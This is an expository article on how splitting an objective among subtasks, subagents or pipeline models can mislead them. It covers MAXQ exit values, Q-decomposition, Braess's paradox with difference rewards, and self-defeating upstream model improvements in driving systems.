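Wrongly defining when a subtask ends can do more damage than a detour. Suppose the robot can also move back to the left, and the programmer lets the second subtask end when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the right room. From most squares in the right room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back through it. The first subtask then starts again and sends the robot back into the right room. Both subtasks end successfully every time, but the robot never reaches the goal. Dietterich fixed this by counting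 only arrival at the goal as success for the second subtask, though he warned that such errors can be hard to avoid in more complex problems.

He also tried letting the parent task reconsider after every step, instead of waiting for a subtask to end. In the version where the passenger can change destination, this made MAXQ perform optimally, because the taxi could abandon a trip to the wrong place. The same change would not stop the robot from choosing the near door. The only useful subtask in the left room is to leave it, and the parent stores a single completion value for leaving from the robot's current square. That value is the same whichever way the robot steps, so the shortest way out still looks best.

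### What a subtask has to know about its successor

Another repair is to include what happens after the exit in the subtask's own value function. Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this for agents whose programmer writes part of the program and leaves some choices for the agent to learn. Their value function has three parts:

$$Q(s,a)=Q_r(s,a)+Q_c(s,a)+Q_e(s,a).$$

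$Q_r$ is the reward earned during action $a$, $Q_c$ is the reward from then until the current subtask ends, and $Q_e$, the exit value, is all the reward after that. In the two-room example, the robot's first step in the direction of each door has these values:

| First step towards | During the step | Rest of the subtask | After the exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near door | −1 | −2 | −9 | −12 |
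| Far door | −1 | −4 | −4 | −9 |

MAXQ compares only the first two columns when it chooses how to leave the room, which gives −3 against −5. Adding the exit value reverses the choice.

The drawback is that leaving the room now depends on where the goal is. Suppose the goal moves to a place 4 steps from the near door and 9 from the far one. The best route then goes through the near door and takes 7 steps. The table gives the trip length for three ways of choosing the door, with the robot always starting from the same square.

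| How the robot chooses a door | Goal in the old place | Goal in the new place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest door | 12 | 7 | 9.5 |
| Exit rewards set for the old goal | 9 | 14 | 11.5 |
| Exit values that take account of the goal | 9 | 7 | 8 |

A subtask that always uses the nearest door needs no information about the goal, so the programmer can reuse it unchanged in any building with the same room. If the goal is equally likely to be in either of two places, this adds an average of 1.5 steps per trip. Exit rewards that were right for the old goal double the length of the trip to the new one, and on average they are worse than no exit rewards. The robot does best if it knows where the goal is, but then it has to learn separate values for each place the goal might be.

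Dietterich saw this as a direct trade-off in the design of hierarchical agents. He preferred subtasks that ignore their context, for the gain in speed, and proposed relaxing this where it did too much harm. His example of the opposite choice was Parr and Russell's approach in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, where the programmer writes partly specified controllers and a learning algorithm makes the remaining choices for the hierarchy as a whole. This finds a hierarchically optimal policy, but information about the goal has to reach every subtask it affects.

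His own results show that the saving depends on the problem. In a large maze that Parr had designed, almost every feature of the state mattered to every subtask. MAXQ stored 52,043 values, while a learner without subtasks stored fewer than 16,704 and Parr reported needing only 4,300. MAXQ still learned about ten times faster than the learner without subtasks.

He also suggested a way to detect when a subtask leaves out too much information. The agent could update each exit reward after every trip, according to what the rest of the task turned out to be worth. If the first subtask doesn't include the goal's location, both doors end up with an exit reward of −6.5, the average of −9 and −4, and the robot goes back to using the nearest door. But the large spread of values at each door would show the programmer that the subtask needs more information.

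Later work suggests that the trade-off is less severe than Dietterich feared. Andre and Russell kept hierarchical optimality while still leaving much out of the state. On two variants of the taxi task, their agents learned better policies faster and could transfer skills from one problem to another. Marthi, Russell and Andre extended the approach in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, which calculates exit values from the value functions of the tasks higher up. In the two-room example, the parent task would supply the value of arriving at each door. Exit values need to cover only the features that the subtask can change and that the parent's later rewards depend on. Which door the robot leaves by is such a feature, so two numbers are enough for any one goal. The taxi's driving subtask needs no exit values because it always ends at its assigned destination.

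When subtasks share a resource, it is harder to decide which one should receive a penalty. Dietterich gave the taxi a fuel tank and a penalty of 20 points for running out of fuel. The penalty occurs while the taxi is driving, but predicting it within the driving subtask would require tracking the fuel level, and the decision to refuel is made in the parent task. Dietterich therefore split the reward by hand, assigning the penalty of 1 point per move to the driving subtask and the penalty for an empty tank to the parent task. He found such splits easy to make in the problems he had studied but left automating them to future research.

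### Subagents that share one robot

Programmers can also split the reward among modules that are all active at once. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) build an agent from several subagents, each with its own reward function. The subagents' rewards add up to the global reward. At every step, each subagent estimates how much reward it would eventually receive after each possible action. It sends these estimates, called Q-values, to a central arbitrator, which adds them up for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

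Writing the objective as a sum of rewards does not make it separable, because every subagent's reward depends on the same actions. Suppose a robot carries two parcels, one for a customer in the east wing and one for a customer in the west wing, and has enough charge left for one trip. It can leave both parcels in a nearby locker, which earns 6 points from each customer, or it can drive to a fork in the corridor and deliver one parcel to its customer's door, which earns 10 points from that customer and nothing from the other. The locker is the better choice, by 12 points to 10.

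Whether the arbitrator finds it depends on how the subagents learn. In *Q-learning*, the most common method, subagent $j$ moves its old estimate part of the way towards

$$r_j+\max_{a'}Q_j(s',a'),$$

where $r_j$ is its reward for the last action, $s'$ is the new state and $a'$ is a possible next action. The maximum is the value of the next action that would be best for this subagent. The east subagent therefore values the fork at 10, as if the robot were sure to turn east, and the west subagent also values it at 10, as if the robot were sure to turn west. The arbitrator sees a total of 20 for the fork and 12 for the locker, so it sends the robot to the fork, where it can earn only 10.

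The error grows with the number of subagents. With ten customers on the same terms, the fork appears to be worth 100 points but still yields only 10, and the robot chooses it over a locker worth 60. More training does not help, because each subagent correctly estimates how much it would get if it alone controlled the robot from then on, but the subagents share control.

*Sarsa*, another standard learning method, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the robot actually takes next:

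$$r_j+Q_j(s',a'),\qquad a'=\text{the arbitrator's next action}.$$

Suppose the arbitrator breaks the tie at the fork by turning west. The west subagent then learns that the fork is worth 10, and the east subagent learns that it is worth 0. The total is 10, so the arbitrator correctly prefers the locker. Russell and Zimdars show that subagents that learn this way lead to a globally optimal policy, whereas local Q-learning does not. This works because all the subagents estimate rewards under the same future behaviour. If they also learn at the same rate, their Sarsa updates add up to exactly the update that a single Sarsa learner would make with the summed reward. The usual guarantee for such a learner then applies if the agent keeps trying every action while gradually shifting to the ones that look best.

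The example also shows why the subagents send values instead of recommending actions, which Russell and Zimdars consider an advantage of their design. After Sarsa learning, the east subagent would recommend the locker and the west subagent the fork. These recommendations tie, but the values show that choosing the locker gains the east customer 6 points and loses the west customer 4. Russell and Zimdars illustrated their results in two domains where the subagents' behaviour must be coordinated. They also found that in some cases a subagent can learn its values from a much smaller set of states and actions than the whole agent faces.

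As with the doors, the correct values are harder to reuse. The east subagent's value of 0 for the fork is right only while the arbitrator would turn west there. If the west customer cancels and the programmer removes that subagent, the robot will still go to the locker for 6 points based on the remaining values, although it could now earn 10 by driving to the fork and turning east. The east subagent has to learn its values again, whereas its Q-learning estimate of 10 would have been right immediately, because the subagent now controls every later action.

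This matters for methods that let users turn parts of a learned reward on and off. *Strategy Masking* (2025) splits an agent's values according to the behaviours they encourage, so that a user can steer the agent towards desirable behaviour by hiding some of those values when it makes decisions. The technique can work during or after training. If the remaining values came from training with all the parts active, they may still reflect choices that the agent no longer makes, just as the east subagent's value for the fork does.

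## Drivers on a road network: rewards that count the effect on others

The subagents in Russell and Zimdars's robot send their estimates to an arbitrator, which chooses one action for all of them. A data network or a city full of self-driving cars has no arbitrator. Thousands of modules choose routes at the same time, and each slows the others down a little. These small delays can add up so much that a new road makes every driver's trip longer.

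### Braess's paradox

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described this effect in 1968, in a paper that Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) translated into English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. In a common version, also given in Heidelberg University's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes $T/100$ minutes when $T$ drivers use it. The roads from Start to B and from A to End are wide and always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly between the two routes, and each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

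The city then builds a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. Drivers can now reach B by the wide road in 45 minutes, or by the narrow road and the link in at most 4,000/100 = 40 minutes. The narrow road is faster however many drivers use it, and the same holds for the second half of the trip. All 4,000 therefore drive from Start through A and B to End, which takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to one of the old routes would need 85 minutes. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

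Closing the link would bring the trip back to 65 minutes, but a limited use of it is slightly better still. If $x$ drivers use the link and the rest split evenly between the old routes, each narrow road carries $2000+x/2$ drivers. The total time in minutes is

$$2\times\frac{(2000+x/2)^2}{100}+45(4000-x)=260{,}000-5x+\frac{x^2}{200}.$$

This is smallest at $x=500$, where it is 258,750 minutes, or about 64.7 per driver. The 500 drivers on the link take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 take 67.5. Any of the 3,500 could save time by switching to the link, so drivers who care only about their own trips will not keep to this arrangement.

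An extra driver on a narrow road delays everyone else there by a hundredth of a minute. Any two drivers therefore delay each other by at most 1.2 seconds over the whole trip, and an engineer who measured the coupling between pairs of modules would probably ignore an effect that small. But when all 4,000 use the link, each driver spends 80 minutes on the road and delays the others by a total of 80 minutes.

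### Two requirements for a local reward

In the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA's Ames Research Center began to study how to choose rewards for large groups of learning modules, which they called collectives. Their 2002 paper *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* sets out two requirements for a module's reward.

A module's reward should be *factored*, meaning that if the module changes its action and nothing else changes, its reward rises exactly when the global objective rises. A reward based on a driver's own travel time is not factored, because the last driver to switch from an old route to the link saves five minutes but adds 35 minutes to the total. Wolpert and Tumer warn that local rewards can add up to the global objective, as the drivers' travel times do, without being factored.

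A simple way to get a factored reward is to give every module the global objective. According to *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, this is often a poor choice in practice, partly because somebody has to collect the results of the whole system and send them to every module. A global reward also tends to fail the other requirement, *learnability*: a module's reward should respond strongly to its own actions compared with those of the other modules. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* describes the module's own effect as signal and the other modules' activity as noise.

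### The difference reward

Wolpert and Tumer's solution is the *difference reward*, which they called the "wonderful life utility" after Frank Capra's film about a man who sees the world as it would be without him. It is the global objective minus what it would have been if a fixed default had replaced the module's action:

$$D_i(z)=G(z)-G(z_{-i},c_i).$$

Here $z$ lists the actions of all the modules, $z_{-i}$ lists them without module $i$'s, and $c_i$ is the default action, which might be to do nothing. This reward is factored. If only module $i$ changes its action, the second term stays the same because it does not contain that action, so $D_i$ changes by exactly as much as $G$.

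For the drivers, let $G$ be minus the total travel time and let the default be staying at home. When everyone uses the link, a driver's difference reward is −160, for 80 minutes of driving and 80 minutes of delay to others. On an old route it would be −125, for 85 minutes of driving and 40 minutes of delay to others. The driver therefore switches, and the total travel time falls by 35 minutes.

Others follow until each narrow road carries 2,250 drivers. One more driver there would spend 22.5 minutes and delay the others by a total of 22.5 minutes, which adds up to the 45 minutes of the wide road. This split, with 500 drivers on the link, is the best arrangement and the only stable one in this network under difference rewards. A city would have to charge a toll to achieve it, but an engineer can write the delay to others directly into a module's reward. For the two modules on the shared server,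 the difference reward would count each action's effect on the other module and be recalculated for every action.

The same network shows why the difference reward is easier to learn from than $G$. Suppose about 2,500 drivers use the narrow road from Start to A, still too many, and one driver is trying out both ways of reaching B. Taking the wide road would cut the total by 5 minutes. But the other drivers are experimenting too, so the number on the narrow road varies by about 30 from day to day, which changes the total by about 150 minutes. If the driver's reward is the total, the driver needs several thousand days on each road to detect the 5-minute difference reliably. In the difference reward, most of this variation appears in both terms and cancels. Only about 0.6 minutes of variation remains, so a few days are enough.

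The reward still has to depend a little on the other drivers. Whether a driver should take the narrow road depends on how many others are on it, so a factored reward must reflect their choices. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* states that, in general, rewards cannot both be factored and have unlimited learnability for every module. A separable objective is an exception, because the other modules' terms cancel completely and leave $D_i=g_i(x_i)-g_i(c_i)$, the module's own local objective minus a constant.

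### Routing packets

Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on simulated data networks with between five and eighteen routers. They compared it with shortest-path routing, where each router sends its packets along the route with the lowest cost for those packets. One network has the same shape as the road network above, but its costs for $x$ packets are $10x$ on the narrow roads, $50+x$ on the wide ones and $10+x$ on the link. When six packets split evenly between the two routes without the link, each has a cost of 83. Adding the link raises this to 92, with two packets on each of the three routes.

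In the experiments, a learning module handled each router's traffic to a given destination. It looked up the past situation most like the present one and chose the link that had earned the best difference reward. The shortest-path routers had considerably more information, since they knew the load on every router. The table gives the average cost per packet over 20 runs.

| Load | Shortest path, no link | Shortest path, with link | Difference reward, no link | Difference reward, with link |
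|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 61.10 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |

The link helps both methods when traffic is light. At a load of 4, the link raises the cost of shortest-path routing by 21 per cent, but raises the cost of the learning modules by less than 2 per cent.

However, Wolpert and Tumer helped the learners with what they call steering, which occasionally replaced a module's decision with one from a version that knew all the loads and calculated the reward exactly. They set steering at 0.5, halfway between no help and full reliance on that version. Without steering, the modules did about as well as shortest-path routing on this network and worse on a larger one. The results are therefore better evidence for the reward than for the simple learning method, which often could not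 make good use of the reward without help.

Wolpert and Tumer rejected a central manager for such networks as brittle and hard to scale, but one can work well on a small network. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment* (2025), a single learner assigned routes to the six travellers one after another and found the best arrangement, which leaves the link unused at these travel times.

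### What would have happened otherwise

The second term of the difference reward describes something that did not happen, so it has to be calculated. Wolpert and Tumer took the recorded loads, deleted all traffic to the module's destination in the same period, and recalculated the cost, without running a simulation. This method requires a formula for $G$, and it keeps the reward factored only if the deletion covers everything the module's action could have changed, including later events. Their version ignored how packets affect later queues, so the reward was only approximately factored.

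When there is no such formula, an engineer can rerun a simulation without the module. Tumer and Agogino did this for air traffic in 2007, with one extra run per agent. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to self-driving cars. It added to each car's reward a term for how much the car's presence changed other drivers' travel times. In a small test network, 12 human drivers and ten self-driving cars chose between a short road where they had to yield and a slightly longer one with priority. With one standard learning method, the self-driving cars averaged 64.1 seconds when their rewards included only their own travel time and 56.8 when the rewards also included their effect on one another. The human drivers' average fell from 70.3 to 50.9 seconds.

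The best arrangement for everyone in this network is for all drivers to take the short road. This is also the only equilibrium among drivers who count only their own time, so the improvement suggests that the extra term made the best arrangement easier to learn. Psarou and colleagues limited the size of the term and weighted it by 200, so it was not an exact difference reward.

On a map of the town of Saint-Arnoult, where the two kinds of optimum differ, the gain almost disappeared. Ten of the 111 drivers were self-driving cars that trained for 300 simulated days. When these cars counted their effect on all drivers, total travel time fell from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds, a drop smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Calculating that effect also takes a lot of computation. Ten cars with two routes each have 1,024 combinations of choices, and covering all of them takes 10,240 extra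 simulations.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a simulated fire on a grid. The simulator can return to any moment and replay it with the same random events. Moghaddasi kept the learning algorithm fixed and changed the reward, with eight training runs for each version. The score is the average burning time per cell, capped and expressed as a percentage, so lower is better.

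Agents that all received the team's reward scored 26.6 per cent, where lower is better. A local reward for treating cells in or next to the fire brought the score down to 24.7, even though it rewarded two agents for treating the same cell and rewarded work that prevented no burning. The difference reward, which compared each step with and without an agent's treatment, brought it down to 20.9 and beat both alternatives in all eight pairs of runs. It kept its lead when Moghaddasi made ground crews carry water and let them start firebreaks from burned ground. The difference reward counted only burning prevented in the same step, so agents got no immediate reward for a firebreak that stopped the fire later.

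The two replays had to use identical random events. With independent events, the variance of the reward was 934 times larger, because chance differences in how the fire spread far exceeded the effect of one agent.

Many systems cannot be restored to an earlier moment, so researchers have tried to learn the missing term. In COMA, a 2018 method, a neural network called a critic learns to predict the team's future reward for each action an agent might take. The agent's credit is the prediction for its chosen action minus the average prediction for all its possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one. In Moghaddasi's comparison, agents trained this way scored 27.0 per cent, no better than those given the team's reward, and half of them had stopped learning by the end.

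Four of the critics explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in the team's results. Yet the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured in replays. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. Credit is a small difference between large predictions, so a modest prediction error can exceed it. An engineer who uses a learned critic should therefore test its credit estimates separately, although Moghaddasi's replays were too noisy to show whether the critics ranked each agent's actions correctly.

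Any fixed default gives a factored reward, but some defaults make the reward hard to learn from. If removing one module stops the whole system, the second term is always the same low number, so the difference reward is as noisy as the global objective. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) draws the default at random from the agent's own past actions instead of choosing it by hand, and uses a learned critic to estimate the result.

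### Arrangements that no module can leave alone

Under a factored reward, when a module acting alone improves its own reward, it also improves the system, but a series of such improvements may not end at the best arrangement. Suppose two drivers can each use road X or road Y. Either road takes 1 minute if one of them uses it and 4 minutes each if both do. The first driver lives beside X and takes 4 extra minutes to reach Y, and the second lives beside Y and takes 4 extra minutes to reach X. If each starts on the road near the other's home, both trips take 5 minutes. Swapping roads would cut the total from 10 minutes to 2.

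With difference rewards, neither driver moves. If the first driver went to X, its own trip would drop to 4 minutes but the other's would rise to 8, for a total of 12. Drivers who counted only their own time would do better here. The first would move to X to save a minute, the second would then leave for Y, and both trips would take 1 minute. The two modules on the shared server had the same problem under strong coupling.

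*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) gives a general result for tolls that charge each driver for the delay they cause. When each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, every equilibrium under such tolls is optimal. When each driver's share is not negligible, the best arrangement is still an equilibrium, but the worst-case guarantee is worse than with no toll. The theorem concerns the worst network of each kind, so it does not mean that such tolls usually do harm. The 4,000 drivers in Braess's network, for example, reach the optimum. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) finds that the guarantee improves as drivers have more to lose by leaving their equilibrium. In the two-driver example, a driver's difference reward would fall by 2 minutes on leaving the bad arrangement and by 10 on leaving the good one.

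Tasks that need several modules at once cause similar trouble. Suppose two robots can together lift a crate worth 10 points, or each carry a parcel worth 1. If both are carrying parcels, a robot that goes to the crate alone lifts nothing and loses its point, so the difference reward gives neither a reason to switch. In 2016, Rahmattalabi and colleagues proposed a remedy called D++, which adds imaginary copies of a module when calculating its reward. With one imaginary partner, a robot at the crate could lift it, so it earns a reward for going there even before the other robot arrives. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead treats the team's reward as a sum of parts, each earned only when a particular group of agents cooperates, and assigns credit to groups of different sizes as well as to single agents.

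## A depth estimator and two detectors: an improvement that makes the system worse

The drivers in Braess's network interfere with one another because they share roads. Machine-learning models in a chain are coupled more directly, because one model's output is another's input. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that replacing an upstream model with a more accurate one can make the downstream models worse, even when engineers retrain them on the new model's outputs.

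They call such a change a *self-defeating improvement*. The new version of a model does better than the old one on the model's own test, but at least one downstream model does worse on its test, even after engineers retrain it on the new outputs with the same learning method. A downstream model that has adapted to the old version's errors will often make more mistakes when those errors change, but the definition excludes cases that retraining fixes.

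The definition is meant for models that engineers train separately. Wu and colleagues list several reasons why separate training is common in large systems, which may contain thousands of models. An outside company may own one model, or two models may run in incompatible software. Some models need retraining every few hours and others far less often. Some, such as decision trees, cannot pass a training signal back to the models upstream.

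### Three sources of downstream error

To explain the effect, Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's error into three parts. Let $R$ be its error rate and $R^*$ the lowest rate that any method could reach from the raw data. Given the outputs of the upstream model $v$, let $R_v$ be the lowest rate that any downstream model could reach, and $R_{v,H}$ the lowest that a model of the chosen type $H$ could reach. Then

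$$R-R^*=\underbrace{(R_v-R^*)}_{\text{upstream error}}+\underbrace{(R_{v,H}-R_v)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{(R-R_{v,H})}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

The *upstream error* grows when the new outputs contain less of the information the downstream model needs. For example, an image model that distinguishes cats from dogs might improve by giving all dogs nearly the same internal description. A downstream model that uses these descriptions to identify dog breeds then loses the differences between breeds, and retraining it cannot recover them.

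The *downstream approximation error* grows when the upstream model's output contains the needed information but the downstream model is too simple to use it. Suppose a sensor model estimates the softness of fruit, and a downstream model should accept only ripe fruit. A third of the fruit is unripe (true softness 2), a third is ripe (5), and a third is overripe (8). The old sensor model reads the overripe fruit as 1 and the other two kinds correctly. The downstream model can use only a single cut-off, so it accepts everything above 3.5 and makes no mistakes. A new sensor model reads all three kinds correctly. The ripe fruit now lies between the two kinds that should be rejected, so any single cut-off gets at least a third of the fruit wrong.

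A downstream model with two cut-offs could separate the fruit again, but it would need enough examples to place both. If real readings vary and the training set contains only a few overripe fruits, the model may put the upper cut-off in the wrong place. This is the *downstream estimation error*, and more training data reduces it. An engineer who finds a self-defeating improvement can therefore try a more flexible downstream model and more data. If neither helps, the upstream model probably has to change.

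A system with two upstream models can fail in another way. Suppose two programs look for pedestrians in 100 images, 50 of which contain one. Program U misses 20 pedestrians and program V misses the other 30, and neither raises false alarms. A downstream alarm goes off when either program finds someone, so it catches all 50. An update then cuts U's misses to 10, but V misses the same 10. The alarm now misses those 10 pedestrians, and retraining it cannot help, because both programs give the same output for those images as for an empty street. Wu and colleagues call this an increase in the *upstream compatibility error*, since the best version of one upstream model depends on the other. They suggest it could arise in advertising, where one model predicts clicks and another predicts purchases. A purchase can only follow a click, so the two models' errors may be related.

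### Better depth, worse detection

Wu and colleagues then looked for the effect in a system like one a self-driving car might use. Two cameras sit side by side, and a nearby object shifts more between their images than a distant one. A neural network estimates this shift, called the disparity, for every pixel. A fixed formula, depth = $C$/disparity, where $C$ depends on the cameras, turns the estimates into a cloud of points in space. Two downstream models use the points and the images, one to detect cars and the other to detect pedestrians.

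The old disparity model was trained to minimize the average error in depth, and the new one to minimize the average error in disparity. Training on depth rewards accuracy at long range far more than training on disparity does, because the same disparity error causes a larger depth error there. If $C$ is 400, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and underestimating it by one pixel gives a depth error of about 0.26 metres. At 40 metres the disparity is 10 pixels, and the same mistake gives a depth error of 4.4 metres.

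The depth estimator was tested on its average disparity error, which fell from 1.28 to 1.21. The old model's error was 1.32 within 20 metres, 1.11 between 20 and 40 metres, and 1.12 beyond that. The new model's error was about 1.2 at every distance, so it was better within 20 metres and worse beyond. (A caption in the paper reverses this.) The overall average improved because most of the tested points were close to the cameras.

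Wu and colleagues retrained the detectors on each model's output, using street scenes from the public KITTI dataset and two detector designs, P-RCNN and F-PTNET. The table gives average precision in three dimensions, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed objects and false alarms. The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres.

| Detector | Old disparity model | New disparity model |
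|---|---|---|
| Cars, P-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, F-PTNET | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, P-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, F-PTNET | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, P-RCNN, trained on near pedestrians only | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, F-PTNET, trained on near pedestrians only | 44.10 | 46.14 |

The paper's text calls pedestrian detection "unchanged" on this measure, but that is true only of F-PTNET, since P-RCNN lost nearly seven points. On a second measure, which compares positions as seen from above, F-PTNET also lost about two points.

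Wu and colleagues explain the results for cars and pedestrians differently. Most cars in the data are fairly far away, where the new disparity model is worse, so the upstream error for cars probably rose. The pedestrians in the test are close, where the new model is better, so the upstream error for pedestrians probably fell. But the pedestrian detector was trained on people at all distances, and the distant ones now appeared as noisier clouds of points, which made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, the new disparity model gave better results with both designs.

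The evidence for the pedestrian explanation is stronger because it comes from changing the suspected cause. The car scores fell by only about one point, and the paper gives a single figure for each combination, so some of that drop could be chance. After the pedestrian repair, only F-PTNET scored higher with the new model than it had with the old model and all the training data. P-RCNN scored 34.20, no better than its earlier 34.42.

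More accurate depth is still useful, since P-RCNN's car score rises to 68.06 with the true disparities. The local objective failed here because it weighted all points equally, although the detectors depend on some much more than others. Counting errors on distant points more heavily would protect the car detector, but it would also give relatively less weight to the near points, which matter most in the pedestrian test.

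### "Changing Anything Changes Everything"

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google drew on their experience of maintaining such systems and summed up the underlying problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns how much weight to give each input based on all the others, so when one input changes, the best weights for the rest may change too. They also noted that improving one model in a group can make the group less accurate if that model's remaining errors overlap more with those of the others, as in the pedestrian alarm.

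Retraining would fix some of their cases, so those cases are not self-defeating in the sense of Wu and colleagues. Suppose a model forecasts delivery times 10 minutes too low in the countryside, and another team adds a second model that adds 10 minutes to correct this. If someone then improves the first model so its forecasts are only 4 minutes too low, the corrected forecasts become 6 minutes too high. Sculley and colleagues warn that a series of such corrections can lead to an "improvement deadlock", where making any single component more accurate harms the system.

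Retraining is possible only if somebody knows it is necessary. Sculley and colleagues describe "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. They recommend restricting access and keeping a frozen copy of a model's output until engineers have checked the new version. But frozen copies go out of date, and maintaining several versions costs money.

An update to a model is *backward-compatible* if it introduces few errors on cases that the old model got right. Suppose an old image classifier is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images and a new one is wrong on only 80, but the old one classified 50 of those 80 correctly. A downstream program that sends the old model's typical mistakes to a human checker may miss many of the 50 new errors. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* found that new errors appear even when the data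 stay the same, because training involves chance. Training on large, noisy datasets often made compatibility significantly worse even when accuracy rose. A related software library lets engineers include compatibility in the training objective.

### Fixed interfaces and whole-system tests

Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, making a model's outputs more predictable, for instance by calibrating them. In a calibrated classifier, about 80 per cent of the cases given a probability of 0.8 are positive. If every version is calibrated, a downstream model can use the probabilities in much the same way after an update. But calibration cannot restore information that the new version has lost, such as the differences between dog breeds.

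A more reliable check is to retrain the downstream models and test the whole system before releasing an update. This would have exposed the problem in the driving experiment, but the work grows with the number of downstream models. Sculley and colleagues mention a check that takes less work, measuring a model's errors separately for different kinds of input. Splitting the disparity error by distance would have shown the loss of accuracy beyond 20 metres before anyone retrained a detector. It would not by itself have revealed that distant pedestrians in the training data could spoil the detection of near ones.

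Whole-system tests can also mislead. Many driving researchers use *open-loop* tests, which compare a planned path with what a human driver did in a recording. In a *closed-loop* test, the plan moves a simulated car, which then has to deal with the consequences. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods and found no significant link between distance from the human path and closed-loop performance. An open-loop score that also covered safety and progress had a correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance. Closed-loop scores also depend on the set-up. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) report that gains from optimizing a driving score can reverse when the simulator uses a different method to turn planned paths into motion.

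### Joint training in driving systems

In joint training, the backpropagation algorithm calculates how a small change to any parameter in any module would affect the final result, so the upstream module learns directly from the downstream error. Wu and colleagues thought this could resolve some cases of self-defeating improvement, but warned that downstream tasks may have conflicting goals. Developers of driving systems have moved from separate modules towards joint training, which makes these systems a good place to look for evidence. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, attributes the move partly to the weak relation between detection measures and planning.

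*DriveRX* (2025) makes one of the most direct comparisons of separate and joint training. It trained the same language-and-vision model on questions about perception, prediction, planning and behaviour, either separately for each task or on all four together, with the same amount of data. Joint training was better on every task, raising the perception score from 24.73 to 32.88 and the planning score from 76.11 to 78.63. However, these scores came from a GPT model grading written answers, and the test involved no driving.

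In systems that do plan a path, joint training can damage the upstream modules. Shen, Taş and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Merge*, studied UniAD, a well-known driving model with modules for tracking, mapping, prediction and planning. They first trained its perception modules and then trained everything together. The joint stage improved mapping but lowered the tracking score from 0.374 to 0.354, and the tracker confused one object with another 1,381 times, up from 816. Shen and colleagues attribute the damage to UniAD's use of the same set of numbers to describe what an object is and how it will move, so that information about motion crowds out information about appearance.

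The lower tracking score does not seem to have led to better planning, which would have made it acceptable. Shen and colleagues gave appearance and motion separate descriptions, which exchange position information but pass no training signal to each other. Tracking then held steady during the joint stage, and the average distance between UniAD's planned path and the human driver's fell from 0.784 to 0.625 metres. In a second driving model, SparseDrive, the same redesign protected tracking but left the distance at 0.643 metres. These were open-loop tests, so they are weak evidence about actual driving.

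Seo, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training*, found a similar conflict in small models for robots that move through crowds. They trained one copy of a model to predict where people will walk and another to plan the robot's path, then merged the changes into a single model. When both tasks' changes were present, using more of one task's changes soon stopped helping. They attribute this to competition for the same parameters. When they kept the 10 per cent of parameters that had changed most for each task, 8 per cent of the parameters kept for either task were common to both. When they kept 50 per cent, the overlap was 39 per cent. But choosing parameters at random would give overlaps of about 5 and 33 per cent, so most of this overlap is not evidence of conflict. The results after merging are better evidence, and they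 reportedly improved when each task had its own parameters.

Training on the global objective alone can also teach a system too little. *PRIX* (2025), a planner that uses only cameras, scored 70.4 on a driving benchmark when trained on planning alone and 82.3 with a perception task added. A local objective can therefore help the whole system even when nobody needs the module's output itself. Planners can also get useful features without one. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained planners to match some of the internal features of large, pretrained vision models. One of these planners, trained with no perception task, scored 92.3 on a later version of the benchmark, higher than the other methods in their comparison.

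Their results also show that upstream improvements usually help. All three existing planners they tested in this way drove better, both on the benchmark and in a closed-loop simulator. But the size of the perception gain did not reliably predict the size of the driving gain. For one planner, the perception score rose by 0.5 to 3.0 points, depending on the vision model, while the driving score rose by 5.2 to 5.7.

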